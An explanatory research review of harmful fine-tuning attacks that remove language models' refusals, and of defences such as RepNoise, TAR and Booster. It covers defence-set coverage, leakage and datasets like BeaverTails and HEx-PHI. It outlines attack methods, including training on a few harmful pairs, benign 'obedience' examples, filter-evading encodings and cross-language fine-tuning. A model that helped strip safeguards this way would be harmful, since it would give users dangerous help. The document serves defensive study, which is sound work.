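# Harmful example sets for training language models against fine-tuning attacks: coverage, leakage and upkeep

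## Why defenders train against harmful examples

Large language models learn to write from very large collections of text, which include much that their developers don't want them to repeat. Developers then train the model to refuse requests for such material, a step they call safety training or alignment. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a general model to their own work, but it can also undo the refusals. A harmful fine-tuning attack is further training that makes a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests, whether or not the person running it intends this. One family of defences prepares the model beforehand by training it against the kind of data an attacker might use, so the defender needs its own harmful examples.

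### How the attack works

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) give a mild example. They asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model for the easiest way to clog up someone's toilet, and it declined, saying it could not advise on damaging another person's property. A compliant answer would explain the method. An attacker collects many such questions, some far more harmful, writes or finds a compliant answer to each, and trains the model to reproduce the answers.

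Attackers fine-tune a model in the same way as honest customers, and only the data differ. For each pair of a question X and an answer Y, the computer calculates a loss, a number that is low when the model gives Y a high probability. It then adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss over all the pairs. The attacker stops when the model has become useful or the computing budget has run out.

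Fine-tuning attacks do not need much data. Rosati and colleagues review the first of them, all from 2023. One attack used 100 question-and-answer pairs against eight models. Others removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones.

For the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 safety training with 1,000 examples and then fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of sentences, mixing in a growing share of harmful pairs. The larger the share, the more often the model answered harmful questions. Its accuracy at the sentiment task hardly changed, so checking only that accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Two other measurements explain the increase in harmful answers. The loss on the original refusal examples rose, which Huang, Hu and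 colleagues describe as forgetting. The loss on harmful answers fell, even for harmful examples that were not in the fine-tuning data.

Some defences try to make the model's refusals harder to remove, and for these a set of refusals is enough. Others try to stop the model from learning harmful answers at all, and the defender then needs to know which direction an attacker's training will push the parameters. The defender can't work this out from refusals alone, but can do so from harmful questions paired with compliant answers, by computing the same loss the attacker would and preparing the model against it.

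### Two settings

In fine-tuning as a service, a company such as OpenAI trains its model on data that a customer uploads, then runs the result on its own servers. The customer controls only the data. Huang and colleagues describe the upload as a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, though the harmful share may be zero. They think carelessness is the more common cause of harmful data, but they also consider a customer who wants to get the company into legal trouble, since the harmful answers would come from the company's servers. The company can screen the upload, change the training procedure or monitor what the model produces later. Screening alone does not catch everything. One moderation model that Huang and colleagues tested let through 7.71% of harmful examples and rejected 3.64% of harmless ones.

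Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and retrain them, so the developer loses control of the model once it is released. The attacker chooses the data, the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) and the number of steps, and may rearrange the model before training. Rosati and colleagues treat stolen models the same way. The only limit they place on the attacker is a budget large enough to fine-tune a model but too small to train a comparable one from scratch.

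Researchers disagree about whether this second setting is worth defending. Huang and colleagues ask why anyone would attack their own copy of a model, and why the publisher should be responsible for the result. The first doubt is not very persuasive. In February 2024 Rosati and colleagues searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models, for the word "uncensored" and found 267 models. Much of the demand seems to come from fiction and role-play, and they found no model that its maker had openly trained for fraud or other crime, so the search is little evidence of how many people mean harm. It does show that people retrain models to remove their refusals. Huang and colleagues also doubt that any preparation can hold against a user who is free to keep training. This objection is harder to answer, and it is one reason to judge a defence by how much work an attacker must do to defeat it.

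### Where a defence can act

An alignment-stage defence changes a model's training before any customer or attacker fine-tunes it, to try to make later harmful fine-tuning fail or become harder. Other defences act during fine-tuning by keeping the parameters close to their starting values, mixing refusals into the customer's data, or filtering that data. A third group repairs the model after fine-tuning, for instance by finding and deleting the parameters that carry the harmful behaviour.

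Only a company that runs the fine-tuning can use the later kinds of defence. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking and testing models, that alignment-stage defences are the ones that remain relevant to both fine-tuning services and open-weight releases, because the protection is in the model's parameters. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, accordingly test one method on both a simulated fine-tuning service and a simulated open-weight release. Alignment-stage defences also have a practical advantage for service providers, because repeating the safety training after every customer's job would be expensive and could damage the skill the customer had paid for.

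A defender who acts early has to do so without seeing the attack. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) considers a setting where the provider never sees the customer's data and does not know what share of it is harmful. The defender therefore has to guess what the attack will look like, and when the method trains against harmful examples, choosing those examples is a large part of the guess.

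### Refusal set, defence set, attack set

Work on these defences uses several collections of text that are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often take them all from the same public dataset.

The refusal set holds harmful questions with safe answers. Developers use it for ordinary safety training, and some alignment-stage defences, including the one in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, use only this set. The defence set holds harmful questions with compliant answers, and the defender trains the model against it. *Antibody* (2026), a defence for fine-tuning services, gives the provider both sets. The attack set is the harmful material the attacker fine-tunes on. In experiments, researchers must choose this set too, and they often add harmless examples to imitate a customer's upload. They also need another list of harmful questions, without answers, to ask the model after the attack.

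The same question about the toilet could appear in any of these sets. The model learns from the refusal set to decline it. The defence set pairs the question with the instructions, and the defender trains the model to make those instructions hard to learn.

### What counts as success

Rosati and colleagues set four conditions for a defence, and call a model that meets them immunised.

*Resistance.* The defender sets a threshold φ, the highest level of harmfulness it will accept. Mₜ is the defended model after t steps of harmful training, and f measures how harmful its answers are. Strong resistance requires f(Mₜ) ≤ φ for every t. Weak resistance allows the model to cross the threshold eventually, but the defender must make this take as many steps as possible, preferably more than the attacker can pay for.

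*Stability.* On harmless tasks the defended model should do about as well as the original.

*Generalisation.* The defence should hold against harmful data that the defender did not have.

*Trainability* requires that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in roughly the usual number of steps. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected. Rosati and colleagues want it anyway, because people with innocent reasons to retrain the model would otherwise have a motive to break the defence.

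In practice, the function f is a harmfulness score that a classifier or another language model gives to the answers. Huang and colleagues list some studies that report the share of answers a moderation model flags, and others in which GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 5. Hossain and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and takes account of whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer is. Because there is no common scale, figures from different studies cannot be compared directly.

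A low score can also mislead, because a model can get one by refusing or by no longer making sense. In a small demonstration, Rosati and colleagues trained Llama 2 to do badly on harmful answers and then attacked it. After 75 steps its answers scored 1.22 out of 5, the same as the original model before any attack. But the sample answer they print from that point, to the question about the toilet, is a string of disconnected words. Hossain and colleagues address a related problem on the attacker's side, where a model complies with everything but is too damaged to be useful. They count an attack only if the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

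Of the four conditions, generalisation bears most directly on the choice of examples. Let D be all the harmful data an attacker might use, and let D₁ and D₂ be parts of it with no item in common. The defender builds the model from D₁ alone and the attacker then trains it on D₂. Combined with strong resistance, the condition is

f(Mₜ) ≤ φ for every step t of training on D₂.

How hard this is depends on how D₁ and D₂ differ. Generalisation is in-domain when both contain the same kind of harm, such as two separate batches of toxic comments. It is cross-domain when the kinds differ, for example when the defender trains against toxic comments and the attacker uses harmful questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues suggest a test of intermediate difficulty, in which the defender leaves one category, such as animal abuse, out of a dataset of harmful questions and the attacker uses that category.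 They leave open how much cross-domain protection is realistic to expect.

### The assumption that the sets do not overlap

Huang and colleagues make the same separation between the defender's data and the attacker's. They assume that the provider has a refusal set and a harmful dataset, but insist that the harmful dataset contain different examples from the ones the attacker uses, because they consider a defence meaningless if the defender already knows the attack data.

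A company that knew exactly which harmful examples an attacker would upload could delete them and would need no special training method. In the open-weight setting, the defender might produce a model that learns badly from those few hundred texts but perfectly well from a paraphrase of them. A test on the same texts would record a success in both cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, call this overfitting to the simulated attacker, and observe that it stays hidden when the test conditions are at or near those the defender trained for.

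It is easy to make the mistake of attacking a defended model with the same harmful examples used to train the defence. In the Llama 2 demonstration, Rosati and colleagues set aside 80 questions for scoring, but from their description they seem to have used the same 300 harmful pairs for the defence and then for the attack. They present the demonstration only as an illustration of how to measure the conditions, and say that real evidence would need far stronger tests.

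A defender's harmful examples can closely resemble an attacker's even when the two sets share no items. If a researcher shuffles one dataset and gives half to each side, both halves have the same sources, style of question and range of topics. According to Huang and colleagues, three well-known methods that use a defence set, RepNoise, TAR and Booster, assume that the defender has harmful data from the same distribution as the attacker's. A real attacker may use data from a different distribution. Li and colleagues describe the defender's data as a finite sample meant to represent a capability that nobody can list in full, while the attacker collects a sample independently.

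### Coverage, leakage and ageing

Coverage is how well the defence set represents the harmful data an attacker might use, in topic, form, language and difficulty. A small set of fairly mild examples would be enough if protection against one kind of harm extended easily to others. Otherwise, the defender needs examples of everything it hopes to prevent.

The set also becomes outdated. Rosati and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the defender and admit that people disagree about it, so the list of things to prevent can change. Attack methods change too. Huang and colleagues recount that after service providers began to screen uploads, researchers found ways to encode harmful examples so that the filter did not detect them. A service provider can add such material to the defence set for its next model, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies already in circulation,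 whose protection depends on the examples available when the model was released.

Leakage is the risk that the defence set, or the model trained on it, reveals the knowledge it was meant to protect. Rosati and colleagues warn that datasets on subjects such as fraud are hard to find, and risky to build because they could help attackers. They suggest keeping such sets private, licensing them strictly, inventing harmless toy subjects that imitate harmful ones, or using data that are already public.

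The last two suggestions make the set safer but reduce its coverage. A set made only of public material adds little to what an attacker can already find, but it has no examples on subjects where public material is scarce. Those are often the subjects where a capable model would help an attacker most. To cover them, someone who knows the answers has to write them down, and if the set were stolen, that part would be more useful to an attacker than all the rest.

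## What the training methods require of the data

The size of a defence set and how dangerous its contents must be depend partly on how the training method uses it. RepNoise, TAR and Booster all train on harmful text, but each computes something different from it, so the data must be collected differently for each.

In the formulas below, θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient of a loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. An ordinary training step moves θ a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

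### RepNoise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's harmful abilities largely intact and only routes around them. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, the activations. If the activations for a harmful text still contain enough information to predict a harmful answer, an attacker can bring the answer back with little training. RepNoise is a way of removing that information before the attacker gets the model. Its loss has three parts:

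L = Lₛ + α·N − β·Lₕ

Lₛ is the average loss on harmless answers, and keeping it low keeps the model useful. Lₕ is the average loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training that lowers L pushes Lₕ up and makes the harmful answers less likely. N measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights α and β set how much N and Lₕ count, and Rosati and colleagues used 1 and 0.001 in their main experiments on harmful questions. (The paper's pseudocode swaps the two letters, but a remark elsewhere in it, that a small β puts less importance on raising the harmful loss, agrees with the formula above.)

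At each step the computer draws a batch of harmful questions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and calculates Lₛ from the refusals. It then runs the harmful answers through the model, records the activations at every layer and compares them with freshly drawn noise using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that needs only samples from each. It calculates Lₕ by predicting the harmful answer from each layer separately, as if that layer were the last, and averaging the losses. Lₕ can grow large enough to dominate the other terms, so in practice the sum uses its logarithm. The computer then adjusts θ to lower L.

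Rosati and colleagues also removed N and Lₕ one at a time. Without N, the model withstood the mildest attack, but its harmfulness score reached 0.71 after the strongest, close to the undefended model's 0.73 and far above the full method's 0.12. Without Lₕ, the score was 0.77 after the mildest attack, compared with 0.47 for an undefended model. So the method needs harmful answers both to train the model to make them unlikely and to scramble the activations they produce.

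The data must contain each question twice, once with a harmful answer and once with a safe one. Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs. A mask excludes the tokens that both texts in a pair share, including the question, from N and Lₕ, because the model must still understand the question to refuse it. When Rosati and colleagues removed the mask, three of six attacks succeeded, with scores from 0.67 to 0.74.

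Pairing makes the data more expensive to collect, as they point out, though the safe half cost them little. They took harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, generated refusals to the same questions with a Llama 2 chat model, and used a classifier to check that the refusals were safe. This gave them 18,106 pairs. Alpaca-7B, a small model without safety training, wrote the harmful answers, and crowdworkers labelled them unsafe, which does not mean that the instructions in them would work.

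Rosati and colleagues derive their loss from an approximate formula for the probability that training on an attacker's dataset D will move the parameters from their starting values to values that fit D. The probability depends on how far the loss on D has to fall and on the gradients along the way. They argue that it is lowest when the activations hold as little information as possible about inputs from D. To reach this result, they drop the random element of training and one other term. A more important limitation for the choice of data is that the defender can remove information only about texts in the defence set, which may differ from D. The two sets were identical in the main experiments, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for the defender. Using other samples from BeaverTails made little difference, but the protection failed against a different dataset of harmful questions.

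### TAR

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, runs the attack in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and then adjust it so that the safeguard survives simulated fine-tuning. The second stage minimises

λ₁·E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂·R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's parameters after an attacker fine-tunes it. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe, and E is an average over a list of attacks the defender has chosen. The retain loss R, computed on ordinary harmless text, adds the usual prediction loss to the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had after the first stage, so that lowering R preserves general ability. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two losses.

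The computation has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop selects an attack from the list and fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful text for 64 steps, measuring T on a separate batch at intervals. The outer loop calculates which change to the copy's parameters would lower T and applies that change to the original model. This approximation treats the attack as a fixed displacement of θ, because an exact calculation would have to trace how a change in θ alters all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times to suppress hazardous knowledge and 100 times to protect refusals.

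These two goals need different data. For hazardous knowledge, the defence set is plain text on the subject, with no safe counterpart. T is the negative of the entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token and is highest when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A low T therefore means that the attacked model is still uncertain about the next token. Tamirisa and colleagues compared this with the more obvious choice of maximising the attacker's loss, which raised the loss only at the beginning of the simulated attack before the attacker quickly brought it back down. Training for entropy eventually kept the loss high throughout the attack.

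The biosecurity data consisted of 7,558 passages on cell biology, which another language model had picked out of a large public collection of text, and 54,258 passages of about 188 words each from a second biology dataset. The text was cut at 256 tokens, so a passage need not be a complete answer. The cybersecurity data consisted of about 18,000 write-ups of hacking competitions, and the chemistry data came from a private dataset. The simulated attacker trains on 80% of each dataset, and T is measured on the other 20%, because earlier work on similar methods had found that performance suffers without this separation.

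To protect refusals, TAR needs a refusal and a harmful answer to each request. T is then the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. This loss falls as the attacked model gives more probability to the refusal relative to the harmful answer, with the original model as the baseline. The simulated attacker fine-tunes on answers that human raters rejected in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) states TAR's objective in this form, with a safe and a harmful answer, but the simulated attack does not require the pairs that the DPO loss does.

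The version with unpaired text did better in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests. Averaged over 26 attacks, the model defended for biosecurity answered 35.2% of multiple-choice questions on the subject correctly, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects also fell, from 67.3% to 54.7%. In the refusal tests, attempts to get harmful answers from the attacked model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The two versions also differ in their loss, training length and test data, so the gap can't be attributed to pairing alone.

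TAR requires the defender to list the attacks it expects. The biosecurity list had six, which combined three data recipes with two learning rates. Two recipes used one biology dataset each. The third, harmless text followed by biology text, was added later, after attacks that combined the two kinds of text had broken earlier versions of the defence. Leaving out the third recipe raised average accuracy over the 26 attacks from 35.2% to 44.9%, and over attacks of the combined type from 29.7% to 58.7%. TAR was also less reliable when the attacker trained only a small set of added parameters, which none of the simulated attacks had done.

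The order of the examples also mattered. In the first release of the work, a bug in a software library made the test attacks go through their data in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. After Tamirisa and colleagues fixed this, the defence still held for 500 steps in nearly all their tests, but its strength at 1,000 steps varied with the order.

The harmless data need checking too. Tamirisa and colleagues used a dataset of ordinary instructions for R that contained a significant amount of the material they wanted to suppress, and the resulting model was vulnerable to attacks through its prompts, without any fine-tuning. They no longer saw the problem after cleaning the dataset and retraining.

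### Booster

Booster simulates only one step of the attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Booster*, designed it for fine-tuning services. With Lₛ now the loss on the refusal set and Lₕ the loss on the defence set, it minimises

Lₛ(θ) + λ·[Lₕ(θ) − Lₕ(θ − s·u)]

Here u is the gradient of Lₕ divided by its length, a unit vector pointing in the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. A harmful training step of length s would move the model from θ to θ − s·u. The expression in brackets is how much the harmful loss would fall in that step, and λ sets how heavily to penalise the fall.

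When s is small, the bracket is roughly s times the length of the gradient of Lₕ. Booster therefore pushes the model towards parameters where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that a step of harmful training lowers it only slightly. The penalty is small whenever the harmful loss changes slowly, even if that loss is already low. RepNoise, by contrast, has a term that makes harmful answers unlikely before any attack.

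Each update needs three gradients. The computer calculates the gradient of Lₛ on a batch of refusals and the gradient of Lₕ on a batch of harmful examples. It then takes the simulated step and calculates the gradient of Lₕ again, on the same harmful batch. With η for the learning rate and ∇ for "gradient of", the new parameters are

θ − η·(∇Lₛ(θ) + λ·[∇Lₕ(θ) − ∇Lₕ(θ − s·u)])

This ignores that u also changes with θ. Accounting for that would require second derivatives, which take a great deal of computation.

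Booster draws refusals and harmful examples in separate batches, so the two don't have to share questions, although each harmful example still needs a question and a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues used 5,000 of each, from an enriched version of BeaverTails. In their experiments, the customer's upload had 1,000 examples by default, 10% of them harmful. These harmful examples came from the same distribution as the defence set but did not overlap with it. The method relies on this resemblance because it simulates an attack step with the gradient of the defence set, while a real attack will follow the gradient of the customer's data.

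### How good the harmful answers have to be

None of the three methods requires harmful answers to be correct or complete. The losses depend on the probability of each token or on the activations it produces, so a useless recipe for a poison counts as much as a working one. The formulas also don't imply a minimum number of examples. The 10,000 pairs for RepNoise, the 5,000 harmful examples for Booster and the 60,000 or so biology passages for TAR are the amounts the researchers happened to use.

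An attacker who wants a useful model will train on competent answers if they are available. Right and wrong answers to the same question often begin the same way and share much of their vocabulary, so training against the wrong ones probably makes it harder to restore the model's willingness to answer. But it may do little to stop the model from learning the details that make the right answer work, because those details never appeared in the defence set. The defence may also be less effective when the attacker's examples cover another subject or use another style. In each case, its effectiveness depends on how similarly the defence examples and the attacker's examples affect training.

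### Why the attacker's speed depends on the data

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studies this dependence in a case simple enough for exact algebra. The defender publishes a feature extractor, a square matrix θ that turns each input into a list of features. The attacker leaves θ unchanged and trains a new final layer, w, to predict harmful outputs from the features, using gradient descent on the squared error. This kind of fine-tuning is called linear probing.

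The attacker's speed depends on how the loss curves as w moves. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Apart from a constant factor it is

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

Each row of X is one of the attacker's inputs, and the superscript T denotes the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The covariance matrix K describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction.

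The condition number κ is the largest singular value of H divided by the smallest, which here is the steepest curvature divided by the shallowest. If κ is large, a step short enough to be safe in the steep direction makes hardly any progress in the shallow one. After t steps, the squared distance between w and its best value is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times what it was at the start. After 100 steps, this limit is about 0.003% of the starting squared distance for κ = 10 and about 90% for κ = 1,000.

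Zheng and colleagues call a model immunised if it meets three conditions. The extractor must make κ much larger for the harmful data than it is for the raw inputs. For the harmless pre-training data, κ must be no larger than it is for the raw inputs. The model must also still perform well on the pre-training task.

Honest users and attackers get the same θ, so the defender can slow attackers without slowing honest users only if the two groups' data differ. If the harmful and harmless inputs had the same covariance matrix, every θ would give both the same κ. More generally, Zheng and colleagues find that the strength of the immunisation depends on the angles between the main directions of variation in the two datasets.

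An example with two features (the author's illustration) shows how this affects the choice of a defence set. Suppose the harmful inputs in the defence set vary equally in both features, while harmless inputs have 100 times as much variance in the second feature as in the first. The defender picks a θ that shrinks the second feature to a tenth of its size, which divides the curvature in that direction by 100. κ then rises from 1 to 100 for the defence set and falls from 100 to 1 for harmless data. The attacker and the honest user can both still reach their best solution, so with these changes in κ the model counts as immunised. But if a real attacker's harmful inputs vary in the same way as the harmless ones, κ is 1 for that attacker too, and fine-tuning is as fast as for an honest user.

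In this linear setting, the harmful outputs do not appear in H, so the defender needs harmful inputs but no answers to them. In a language model, however, every token of an answer becomes part of the input for the next token, so the answers affect the features. An attacker can also change the parameters in all of a language model's layers, and with them the features. Even in the linear case, an attacker who can see an invertible θ could undo it by multiplying the features by its inverse. Common optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size for each parameter separately, which can make a large κ less of an obstacle than it is for plain gradient descent.

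Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their theory and deep networks, but report that their algorithm was still effective on two kinds of image classifier, ResNet and ViT. Their analysis gives good reason to expect a defence to depend on the harmful data, but it can't predict how much protection a language model would lose when those data change.

### A toy calculation of overlap

The following calculation is this report's own illustration, not a result from any of these papers. In it, a is the gradient of the attacker's loss on the attack set, and d is the gradient of the same kind of loss on the defence set. The cosine c of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The calculation assumes a defence that prevents any movement along d and leaves every other direction free.

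Without the defence, a small step with learning rate η lowers the attacker's loss by about η‖a‖², where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The part of a that lies along d has length c‖a‖. Once the defence removes it, the squared length of what remains is ‖a‖²(1 − c²), by Pythagoras' theorem, and the step lowers the loss by η‖a‖²(1 − c²). The share of first-step progress left to the attacker is therefore

1 − c²

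Protection falls quickly as the two sets diverge. The attacker keeps 19% of the progress at a cosine of 0.9, 51% at 0.7 and 91% at 0.3, where the defence has little effect. If every later step lost the same share, the attacker would need about 5.3 times as many steps at 0.9 and 1.1 times as many at 0.3.

Some evidence suggests that the gradients of different harmful examples overlap. Huang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning also lowered the loss on unseen harmful examples, which for a small step happens only when the gradients of the training and unseen examples point partly the same way. By contrast, fine-tuning on harmless sentiment data alone slightly raised the loss on harmful examples. These measurements don't give the cosine between the gradients or show whether they would still overlap if the harmful text came from a different source.

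A real defence set has many examples, so it can block more than one direction. If the blocked directions are at right angles to each other, their squared cosines add up. One direction with a cosine of 0.6 leaves the attacker 64% of the progress, and two such directions leave 28%. In this picture, an example whose gradient points the same way as another's adds nothing, so a thousand near-copies protect no better than one.

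The calculation leaves out several things. RepNoise, TAR and Booster do not simply delete a direction, and optimisers such as Adam do not follow the gradient exactly. The loss may have to fall only a little, or a great deal, before harmful answers return. The most serious omission is that real attacks take many steps. The gradient changes after each one, and an attacker who moves sideways at first may reach a point where the blocked direction is useful again, or where the defence no longer blocks it. Tamirisa and colleagues trained TAR against simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps, then ran a real attack of 1,000 steps on biology text that the defence had not used. The longer the simulated attack, the longer the attacker's loss stayed high before it began to fall.

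## What existing harmful datasets contain and leave out

Defenders often take their harmful examples from public datasets that other researchers built for different purposes. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 112 were meant only for testing. A test can work with harmful questions alone, but most defence sets also need answers, so defenders have fewer than 144 datasets to choose from.

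BeaverTails and HEx-PHI, two widely used datasets, cover the topics of harmful requests better than they cover the requests' forms and languages or the technical depth of the answers.

### BeaverTails

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with more than 28,000 questions that people wrote to provoke harmful answers from chatbots. Many came from a collection by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, and others from a safety test for Chinese language models. Ji and colleagues kept only the first question of each conversation and added context to questions that were too short to understand. The average question has about 14 words.

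Alpaca-7B then wrote several answers to each question. To get varied answers, Ji and colleagues set its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to a high 1.5. About 70 crowdworkers checked each question and answer as a pair for 14 kinds of harm and marked the pair safe only if they found none. A hostile question with a harmless answer therefore counts as safe.

The larger release has 99,734 different question-and-answer pairs, but only 16,851 different questions. Its size is usually given as 333,963 pairs, which is the number of annotations, because an average of 3.34 workers labelled each pair. Of these annotations, 55.36% are "unsafe". If the same share holds for the different pairs, a defender has about 55,000 harmful answers.

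Repeated pairs matter when a researcher divides the dataset between defender and attacker. If a pair occurs three times and each copy goes to a random side, there is a 75% chance that both sides receive it. Even after the repeats are deleted, the two sides can still share questions, because the average question has about six different answers. If six answers are divided at random, both sides receive the question 97% of the time. To avoid this, the researcher has to divide the dataset by question.

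### HEx-PHI

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, built HEx-PHI to measure how much fine-tuning had damaged a model's refusals. They took its topics from OpenAI's and Meta's usage rules for their models, and collected 30 questions for each of 11 prohibited uses, 330 in all. Some questions came from Ganguli and colleagues' collection and some from another public set of harmful prompts. Others were written by language models, including a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards Qi and colleagues had removed. The team also edited questions from longer conversations so that a compliant model would give the harmful material in its first reply, for example by adding a request for step-by-step instructions.

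HEx-PHI contains questions but no answers, and Qi and colleagues at first shared it only with selected researchers on request. Their attack used a separate set of 100 harmful questions with answers, which later papers call PureBad. The two sets are easy to confuse. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), for example, names HEx-PHI as a source of harmful fine-tuning data, but then explains that the training examples come from PureBad.

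A revision of HEx-PHI on 19 August 2024 removed the questions on child abuse to avoid spreading child sexual abuse material, according to a footnote in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026). This left 300 questions in 10 categories. Some later papers still give the old description. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* describes 330 questions in 11 categories, and *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also gives 11 categories, although its tests use only five. Papers that report results on HEx-PHI may therefore have used different questions.

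### The topics compared

The table matches each BeaverTails category with the closest category in the first published version of HEx-PHI. The matches are approximate because neither team based its list on the other's.

| BeaverTails | Closest in HEx-PHI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensive language | Hate, harassment, violence | HEx-PHI combines hate with violence |
| Discrimination, stereotype, injustice | Hate, harassment, violence | HEx-PHI has no separate category for stereotypes |
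| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | Hate, harassment, violence; illegal activity | BeaverTails includes help with non-violent crimes |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | Fraud and deception; economic harm; malware | BeaverTails puts hacking here; HEx-PHI counts gambling as economic harm |
| Privacy violation | Privacy violation | Little difference |
| Drug abuse, weapons, banned substances | Physical harm; illegal activity | HEx-PHI combines weapons with self-harm |
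| Non-violent unethical behaviour | Fraud and deception, in part | BeaverTails includes lawful lying and cheating |
| Sexually explicit, adult content | Adult content | Little difference |
| Controversial topics, politics | Political campaigning | BeaverTails concerns one-sided opinions; HEx-PHI concerns campaigning and lobbying |
| Misinformation on ethics, laws and safety | Fraud and deception, in part | BeaverTails includes dangerous mistakes as well as deliberate deception |
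| Terrorism, organised crime | Illegal activity | HEx-PHI has no separate category |
| Self-harm | Physical harm | HEx-PHI has no separate category |
| Animal abuse | None | |
| Child abuse | Child abuse content | HEx-PHI no longer has this category |
| None | Tailored financial advice | |

Neither BeaverTails nor HEx-PHI has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which tests systems for detecting harmful requests, includes one. Questions about these weapons could still appear under "weapons" in BeaverTails or "physical harm" in HEx-PHI, but a defender can't tell from the category names how many there are or how difficult they are.

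HEx-PHI also leaves out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions, all of which OpenAI's policy prohibited. Qi and colleagues omitted them because they found that OpenAI's models mostly helped with these requests anyway. Their list therefore depends on both what the companies prohibited and what the models refused in 2023.

Some datasets cover their categories more evenly than others. HEx-PHI originally had 30 questions per category, whereas in BeaverTails violence is common and child abuse and animal abuse are rare. Ji and colleagues, who built BeaverTails, acknowledge this imbalance and note that their categories overlap, so an example of hate speech often counts as discrimination too.

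Harmful requests from real users are distributed differently across categories. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, combines 10 harmful requests in each of 14 categories with 60 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, added to reflect what people naturally ask. Hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation account for 44 of the 60, even though the researchers capped the number from each category. None of the 60 falls under indiscriminate weapons.

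A defence set with the same proportions as real requests would therefore have very little on weapons, where a successful attack could do the most damage. Equal numbers in every category would reflect neither how often people ask for something nor how dangerous it is. People who chat with a model may also want different things from people who retrain one, so even a perfect sample of conversations might not show what attack sets contain.

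### Forms of request and language

Most BeaverTails examples are short, direct questions with direct answers, but an attacker's training data can look different. Qi and colleagues wrote 10 examples with no toxic content that trained GPT-3.5 to treat obedience as its first priority. After 10 passes through them, the model fully complied with 87.3% of the HEx-PHI questions, compared with none before. Another attack in Huang and colleagues' survey uses 5,000 harmless examples in which each answer begins with a refusal and then complies. The model then answers harmful questions in the same way.

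A defence set of harmful questions and answers contains nothing like these examples. Huang and colleagues expect that defences which simulate an attack with harmful data will work best against attackers who also use harmful data. According to their summary, RepNoise and TAR were tested only against plain harmful data, while Booster was also tested against wholly harmless uploads.

More datasets may not make the requests more varied. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the 144 datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contain natural conversations between users and models. Of the 102 datasets published since 2023, 21 consist entirely of questions generated by language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. Such questions are easy to produce, but they may repeat the phrasing and topics that one model tends to choose.

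Language coverage is even narrower. 113 of the datasets are only in English, and another 10 are only in Chinese. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators translated the examples automatically from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages. Translated examples can be used to test whether a defence works in another language, but the questions are still the ones English speakers thought to ask.

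This gap matters because an attack can work across languages. Huang and colleagues describe experiments by Poppi and colleagues in which a few harmful examples in one language weakened a multilingual model's safeguards in all its languages. If a model's defence set is in English, an attacker could therefore fine-tune the model in another language and then use it in English. The defence would have to block training on text unlike any of its own examples.

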